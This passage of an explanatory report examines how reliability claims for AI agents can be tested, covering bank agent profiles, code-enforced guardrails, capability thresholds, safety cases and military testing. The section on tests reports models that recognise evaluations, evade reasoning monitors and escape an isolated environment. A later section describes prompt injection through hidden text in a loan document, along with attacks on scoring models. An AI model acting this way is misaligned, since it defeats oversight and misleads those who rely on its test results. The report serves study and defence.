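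Each minimum standard is pass or fail, and missing one blocks the profile no matter how good the agent's average is. This prevents a good average from hiding a specific failure, as happened when Waymo's crash rate stayed low while its cars were entering closed lanes.

The autonomy tier is the hardest entry to check because it depends on what the loan officers do. If the logs show that officers approve nearly every proposal immediately and never edit or reject one, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, even if the software requires approval. Hsu and colleagues also suggest testing officers by planting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If officers catch all of 60 planted errors, the bank can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 errors of that kind.

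Suppose the agent proposes a wrong entry in one case in 200. If officers miss one in 20 of these errors, about one case in 4,000 ends with a wrong entry. If they become careless and miss half, the rate rises to one in 400. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state can be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an inattentive person.

The validity period limits how much evidence real cases can provide. Hsu and colleagues use one month in both of their worked examples. If the loan agent handles 2,000 applications in a month without an error, its record supports a claim of fewer than one error in about 670. A claim of fewer than one in 10,000 needs 30,000 error-free cases, so most would have to be simulated. Many banks also rent their models from other companies, and a supplier's update can invalidate the profile sooner.

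There are three levels of evidence for a profile. At Level 1, the bank describes the agent from its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does. The profile's overall level is the lowest level for any of the four parts of the boundary. If an assessor has tested the loan agent's controls but the bank has only described the agent's autonomy tier, the profile is at Level 1.

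Writing a profile for every agent may be impractical where staff build their own. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues propose giving such a platform its own profile, which sets an upper limit on what any agent built there can do. The agents' own profiles then assume that this limit holds, as in assume-guarantee reasoning, so a single breach invalidates all of them.

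Profiles do not cover fairness or compliance with consumer law, which are central to lending. The loan agent could meet every standard in the table and still misread the income of self-employed applicants more often than that of employees. If self-employment is more common in one ethnic group, its members would be affected by these errors more often. Khlaaf's category of protected characteristics would prompt assessors to look for this problem, so a bank would benefit from using it alongside profiles.

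The profile is still only a proposal. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) makes a similar proposal, also untested, and illustrates it with a fictional bank.

### The gap in US bank guidance

US regulators have not told banks how to validate such an agent. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though it adds that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls it chooses for them.

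In the loan example, the guidance would apply to a conventional statistical credit score but not to the agent that reads the score and recommends what to do with it.

The exclusion has limited legal effect because the guidance is not binding for any model. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

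Much of the guidance would suit agents anyway. It recommends further analysis before a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. A bank could apply both rules to its agents without waiting for regulators.

The law firm Davis Polk reported that the regulators had promised to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was only planned as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

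### Do enforced limits work?

Developers can put a rule in the agent's instructions and trust the model to follow it, or they can enforce the rule in ordinary code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call the second method a *symbolic guardrail*. For an airline's customer service agent, it works like this:

1. The model asks to use the tool that cancels a ticket.
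2. Before running the tool, the code checks that the ticket belongs to this customer and that the customer has not already flown.
3. If both conditions hold, the tool runs.
4. If not, the code blocks it and tells the model which rule the request broke, so the model can try something else.

Hong and colleagues examined how many rules code could enforce for three agents: an airline booking agent, a voice assistant for cars and a medical records agent. They wrote the medical rules with the help of language models because the original test had none. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks.

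They then ran each agent with and without the checks. The agents had the rules in their instructions both times.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

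With the checks on, no run could break these rules, because the code rejects every request that fails a check. Hong and colleagues therefore did not need to measure this. The checks did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The number rose for the car assistant and the medical agent by more than chance would likely explain, but the increases for the airline agents were small enough to be due to chance. The error messages may have helped by prompting the model to look for a permitted solution.

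Both models are well behind current ones, which probably break fewer rules. But a better model only lowers the failure rate, which testers still have to measure. Hong and colleagues paid about $80 for each run of 50 to 300 tasks. At that price, the 30,000 tests needed to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would cost roughly $8,000 to $48,000. A bank could afford this, though it might struggle to write 30,000 realistic and independent cases. For a rule enforced in code, testers need to show only that the check is correct and that the agent cannot get around it.

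The medical agent also shows the value of narrow tools. It broke an enforceable rule in 39% of runs when it had two general tools for sending requests to the database, and in 23% when it had eight specific tools. When simulated users tried to trick it into breaking the rules, the rates were 78% with the general tools and 62% with the specific ones.

The other 26% of the rules still depend on the model. Code cannot reliably check whether an agent has invented a fact, or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Some rules that code could enforce also require expert knowledge. Hong and colleagues left out ten medical rules because they lacked details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

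General-purpose agents are the hardest case. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents, 55 of them for general-purpose agents. None of the 55 included checkable rules that applied across all of the agent's tasks. An instruction to refuse "anything unsafe", for example, is too vague for a programmer to enforce.

Even when rules are clear, a set of tests can easily miss many of them. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "operational envelope" much like the boundary in Hsu and colleagues' profile. They tested whether a structured description of an industry's rules helps a language model write better test cases for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. They did not test whether software can keep an agent inside the envelope.

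Each set had 30 test cases, and the researchers checked it against 25 legal requirements. On average, sets based on the structured description covered 48.3% of the requirements, and sets based on imagined types of user covered 33.1%. The structured description was not significantly better than giving the model only the agent's role and industry, which covered 41%. Tests based on the structured description found 40% of the faults that the researchers had planted in the agents, compared with between 48% and 57% for the other methods.

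Tuan and Sanyal propose approving an agent automatically if it passes at least 95% of its tests. With 30 tests, an agent could fail one and still be approved, even if the failure was a payment to a criminal. Hsu and colleagues' minimum standards avoid this problem. Thirty tests are also far too few, since even a perfect score supports only the claim that the agent fails less than one time in ten.

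### Releasing a model because it lacks an ability

Makers of general-purpose models cannot control every tool or use, so for the most serious harms they also argue that the model is not capable enough to cause them. They set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model could give substantial help with, for example, making a biological weapon. If tests show that the model is below the threshold, the maker can release it without the safeguards that the threshold would require. This argument does not depend on users keeping to any limits, because a model that lacks the ability cannot do the harm even if a user wants it to.

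Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, "with some uncertainty". It had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, calling it a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

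In November 2026, Anthropic again concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Below that threshold, Anthropic can argue from the model's lack of ability. Its models have reached the lower threshold, so there it has to rely on safeguards and restricted access. It gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic developed a separate series, Claude Fable, to make similar abilities more widely available, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

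Showing that a model cannot do something is difficult. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. It has a 36% chance of failing 20 test attempts in a row, but someone who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked.

The result also depends on how the testers use the model. Reid and colleagues note that the same model can do more with a better harness. A test with a basic harness may therefore underestimate what users could achieve a few months later.

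*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people, including experts, tried to get useful help from the model. These exercises can reveal weaknesses in judgement that an automated test would miss, but they are slow, and their results depend partly on the participants' skill.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Steady improvement on individual steps can produce such a jump. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task on about 11% of attempts. If the next model gets each step right 95% of the time, the completion rate rises to about 60%.

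Good tests of the new model would still detect the jump before release. But the developer might not have the necessary safeguards ready, and its own staff might already be using the model. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes setting lower warning levels in advance, each with a response the developer has promised. This would give the developer more time to prepare and make it harder to explain away an awkward result, although a large enough jump could still pass several levels at once.

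### When a model can recognise a test

Tests of cars, aircraft and retinal programs assume that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. That assumption is no longer safe for advanced language models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, described more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in a review of the system card.

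A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. But if it behaves better during tests, the third premise in the argument for reliance fails, because the tests no longer match real use. The stated conditions can be identical in both, with the same type of loan, customer and tools, but the model might notice a detail that nobody thought to list, such as an implausible name or a database with only a few customers.

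In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the tests it does not recognise count as evidence. If it passes 30,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, only 3,000 count, and the clean record supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If it recognises 99%, the record supports only a claim of fewer than one in 100. If it recognises them all, further tests of the same kind add no evidence.

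Hsu and colleagues list this problem among their open questions. One partial solution is to test on real cases without acting on the results, which engineers call *shadow mode*. Tuan and Sanyal used it to test an agent that screens new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Someone inventing test cases might not have thought to include such names.

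Shadow mode suits an agent that only reads and recommends. An agent that changes records and then checks them would find its changes missing, which could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

Enforced limits are more valuable here, because code that blocks a payment works the same way whether or not the model has recognised a test. But they can still fail. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a July evaluation had got out of an environment thought to be isolated. Developers therefore have to test the barriers as well as the model. They can tell the model to try to get out, which makes it less important whether it recognises the test. If the model doesn't get out, they still have to consider whether it was really trying.

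## Rare severe errors, hostile opponents and limits redrawn after a failure

Good results on thorough tests may not justify relying on a system. A low error rate can include a few catastrophic errors, and an opponent can seek out the situations in which the system fails. A developer can also decide after each failure that the system was outside its limits, so that no failure counts as evidence against its reliability within them.

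### Reliability without insight

In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism*, which applies reliabilism to computers. On this view, people can justifiably believe the output of a reliable process even if nobody can follow how it works. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant context, so the view fits with trusting a system within operating limits.

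Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that making algorithms transparent, as some critics prefer, only moves the problem. Suppose a second program reports that a skin cancer classifier based its answer on a mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be as hard to inspect as the first. Durán and Jongsma look instead for evidence outside the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four sources of such evidence from the 2018 paper as verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

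Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability is enough to decide what to do. A doctor with good reason to believe a diagnosis may still have to work out with the patient whether treatment is desirable.

### Two systems with the same error rate

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that reliability cannot depend on frequency alone, because some errors are too rare to change a system's success rate but bad enough to destroy trust in it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a face recognition program that places suspects at crime scenes. The program has an excellent record, but then it wrongly places an innocent person at a crime scene. For Humphreys, one such error can be enough to stop calling the program reliable.

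An invented example shows why the objection is strong. Two programs recommend drug doses, and each makes one error in 1,000 prescriptions. All of program A's errors are doses 10% too high, but one in 100 of program B's errors is ten times the correct dose.

| Per million prescriptions | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Doses 10% too high | 1,000 | 990 |
| Doses ten times too high | 0 | 10 |
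| Total errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total harm, if a tenfold overdose is 10,000 times as bad as a small one | 1,000 | 100,990 |

Program B does about 100 times as much harm, but an ordinary test would probably not distinguish the two. In 30,000 test prescriptions, each program would make about 30 errors, and B would have a 74% chance of making no tenfold overdoses. Testers would need about three million prescriptions without a tenfold overdose to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. Adding code that rejects any dose above the drug's maximum would take less work.

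### Durán's reply

Durán accepts that severe errors are a problem for reliabilism but denies that a single severe error should always end trust in a system. His reply depends on what caused the error.

The error may be a random fault, which Durán calls *epistemic bad luck*. Someone checks this by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same severe error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.

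If conditions have changed, Durán recommends suspending trust instead of revoking it. A face recognition program designed for uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Trust can resume when the masks come off or when engineers extend the program to handle them.

The original evidence of reliability may also have been the wrong kind. Durán discusses a network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. This figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test data, with no theory of what makes someone a criminal. Durán's *anti-defeat clause* lets people keep relying on such evidence only until a better standard shows that it was inadequate.

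Finally, nobody may have considered the relevant question. A program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. For such cases, Durán proposes outside scrutiny, like a doctor checking the patient's history before acting on a serious accusation.

The rerun test is the weakest part of this reply. A fixed image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same photograph, so the test would class nearly all its errors as systematic. A language model's output can vary between runs. If the model makes a particular severe error on 10% of runs, a rerun has a 90% chance of not repeating it, so a rerun without the error is little evidence of bad luck. Some failures also can't be repeated. In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself soon after launch because its guidance software converted a velocity to a number format too small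 to hold it. The software had worked on Ariane 4, which flew differently. Durán treats this as a case of inadequate evidence, not bad luck.

A safety claim can avoid much of the dispute by giving severe errors their own maximum rate. Suppose a dosing program recommends its first tenfold overdose within 50,000 prescriptions. If its maker claimed a rate of at most one in 100,000, the chance of at least one such overdose in that many prescriptions was up to 39%, so the overdose is not very surprising. If the maker claimed at most one in 100 million, the chance was no more than 0.05%, and the claim is probably false. Humphreys's objection therefore succeeds against a claim that states only an overall error rate, but it doesn't show that every severe error refutes every claim of reliability.

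The maximum rate must also depend on what is at stake. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a driver who passes a crowded bank on a Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. The driver can rely on that memory if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but not if it would mean disaster. They add that reliability depends on the user as well as the machine. For example, a police officer who knows that a rescue robot maps radiation from solid objects only will not treat a map that shows no radiation as proof that a contaminated laboratory is safe, but an untrained officer might.

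### Opponents who look for failures

The test-count formula assumes that situations arise in use as they did in testing. An opponent breaks this assumption deliberately. If a system fails on one input in 10,000, an attacker who can find and reproduce a failing input can make the system fail every time.

An attacker who tries random inputs on this system has a 95% chance of causing an error within about 30,000 attempts. For a system ten times as reliable, the same chance would take about 300,000 attempts, which a program making ten a second could complete in just over eight hours. Attackers can often succeed in fewer attempts by choosing inputs more carefully than at random.

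A proof that covers every input in a region, like those for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, avoids this problem because it holds no matter who chooses the input. Where no proof is possible, developers can hire people to attack the system (*red-teaming*). The results support a claim about attackers rather than inputs. If 20 independent teams each spend a week on a system and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in seven similar teams would succeed. That claim doesn't cover an attacker who has a year to spend or knows a technique that none of the teams knew, so the stated operating limits should include the attackers' skill, access and time.

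### Testing AI agents for military command

Opponents matter most in war. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced a network of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. It promised "rigorous testing". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked what such testing could establish. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

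They found that established methods make eight assumptions about the system under test and that AI agents weaken all eight. One is that testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample from each. In their example, an agent proposes two changes to the deployment of forces. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other, an hour before the attack, removes the unit that protects the main attacking force. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester could put them in the same class and test only the harmless one.

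Richard and colleagues considered borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. They concluded that driving conditions, such as weather, road types and speeds, are relatively easy to state in advance, but that conditions in a contested military setting are not. Unlike the weather, opponents adapt to the system, and an enemy whose decoy fails will try another. A list of enemy tactics that was complete when testing started can therefore be out of date a month after the system enters service.

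They answer the objection by making narrower claims, which they think the evidence could support if testing methods mature. For example, the military could trust an agent for a stated role, such as planning, while software checks its most consequential actions against fixed rules before they take effect. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of the methods and agents, without running trials. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

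### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, sets testing rules for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, and for some that automate only part of that process. It does not cover systems that are not weapons, so a planning agent may fall outside it. Its January 2023 text includes these requirements:

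- Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. Otherwise, it must stop or ask its operator for more input.
- Before the weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
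- Once it is in service, the military must monitor whether changes in the design or surroundings call for more testing.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A new enemy tactic can therefore invalidate the approval even if nobody has changed the weapon.

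The rules have gaps. They set no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence." Some human-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles are exempt from the senior review, and officials can request a waiver in cases of urgent military need.

The text may also have changed. In a March report, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest update to January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

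Congress may make the directive's review process law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee text that would do this and require a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

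### Adversarial inputs in civilian systems

Civilian systems face opponents too. An *adversarial input* is one designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. For AI agents, a common form is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read.

A loan applicant could add white text on a white background to an income record, telling the bank's AI loan agent to record an income of $200,000. If the applicant is an existing customer asking for a permitted type of loan, every stated condition still holds. The bank might find no such document in two thousand ordinary applications, then receive dozens a week after the trick spreads online. Richard and colleagues note that checking an input's format or range does not show that its content is safe.

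Attackers can also exploit the connections between systems that are safe separately. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Attackers can also target the software that scores an agent's behaviour. In another study they cite, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the scoring model's false positive rate by up to 90%.

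The best defence is often to limit what a successful attack can achieve. The bank could take incomes directly from payroll records. Or it could require a loan officer to compare the agent's figure with the original document, so that an applicant who fooled the agent would also have to fool the officer.

### Limits redrawn after a failure

Narrowing the limits after a failure is often the right response. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, for example, immediately reduced the danger to road workers. Narrowing becomes a problem if a developer uses the new limits to remove old failures from the record.

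Suppose a taxi fails at random on one trip in 5,000, whatever the conditions. In 30,000 test trips it fails six times. The company looks for something unusual about each failed trip and finds a wet leaf on a camera, a parade, a low sun and so on. It excludes all six conditions, each of which covers 1% of trips. The remaining 28,200 trips contain no failures, which seems to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 9,400. But the taxi hasn't improved, and it will fail between five and six times on average in the next 28,200 trips inside the new limits.

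The company could repeat this after every test, because every failure has something unusual about it. No result could then count against the claim, so a clean record inside the limits would not be evidence for it either. The limits would also shrink. Ten exclusions that each remove 5% of the remaining trips would leave only about 60% of the original service.

Durán's advice to suspend trust when conditions change can be abused in the same way. Suspending trust in a program when people wear face masks is reasonable if its documents already specified uncovered faces. It would be much less reasonable for the makers of NarxCare to announce, after the error, that the program was never meant for people whose pets take medication.

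### Keeping the claim open to refutation

The simplest remedy is to fix the limits before testing and keep a dated copy. If the company later narrows them, the earlier failures still count against the original claim, and the narrower one needs new tests. In the taxi example, a fresh run of 30,000 trips would probably expose the problem, since a car that fails once in 5,000 trips has only about a 0.25% chance of completing them all without failing. The company can still narrow the limits the same day to protect people, but it can't yet advertise the narrower claim as tested.

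The developer must also decide in advance what counts as a failure. Otherwise, it can dismiss an accident by saying that the system had already left its limits, even if the monitor didn't detect this. The following rules would prevent that.

| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The system made an error inside its limits | Failure |
| The system left its limits and the monitor missed it, with or without harm | Failure |
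| The monitor caught the exit, but the fallback did not work | Failure |
| The monitor caught the exit and the fallback worked | Not a failure, but record the exit |
| A user ignored a warning and left the limits | Failure if the safety claim relied on users to obey warnings |

The US weapons directive also defines failure broadly, including losses of function caused by jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a failure from the count just because the enemy caused it.

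Finally, the developer should state which events would end the claim. A software update, or any of the other triggers in the proposed profiles for financial agents, makes the evidence out of date without showing that the claim was false. Other events should count as refutation. If a taxi fails on average once in 10,000 trips, the chance of seven or more failures in 30,000 trips is only about 3%. A company that claims a rate below one in 10,000 could therefore promise to withdraw the claim if it records seven failures within 30,000 trips. For severe errors, the number should be much lower, often one.

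### What a safety case records

A safety case can keep all these commitments in one place. Richard and colleagues describe its three parts as claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. They consider the argument the weak point for AI agents, because a developer can complete every required test without showing that the results apply to the system in use.

A good safety case also records doubts, which engineers often call *defeaters*. Part of one for an invented taxi service might look like this.

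| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car fails on fewer than one in 10,000 trips inside its limits | 30,000 trips without a failure | Few of the trips passed a stopped school bus | Seven failures in the next 30,000 trips, or one serious injury caused by the car |
| The car detects when it leaves its limits | Trials of its map and rain sensor | Ice could block the rain sensor | One exit that the monitor misses |
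| The tests match real use | Traffic counts and a fixed software version | People may learn to stop the cars with traffic cones | A software update or a move to a new city |
| The car reaches a safe state after an exit | 3,000 test stops, some in fog | Nobody has tested a stop during a power cut | One stop that blocks a railway crossing |

For each doubt, the company would then explain why the evidence is still enough or what it is doing to address the doubt. For example, it could test the cars with school buses on a closed course, or keep the cars off school routes until it has.

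Recording assumptions also helps when someone reuses a system. The Ariane guidance software depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity staying below a limit. If a safety case had listed this condition and required a new check for any new flight path, engineers would have had a clear reason to test the software against Ariane 5's trajectory.

Developers have an incentive to leave out awkward doubts, so someone independent must be able to add them. Schmidt and Blatt propose that certifiers do this kind of work, because most users cannot assess a system themselves. They would require developers to give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them.

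Some doubts will remain because nobody knows how to test them. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning each doubt an owner and setting conditions under which its acceptance expires. In the taxi example, a named manager might accept the risk of a power cut for six months. If nobody has tested a stop by then, the company would have to suspend the service or justify the risk again.
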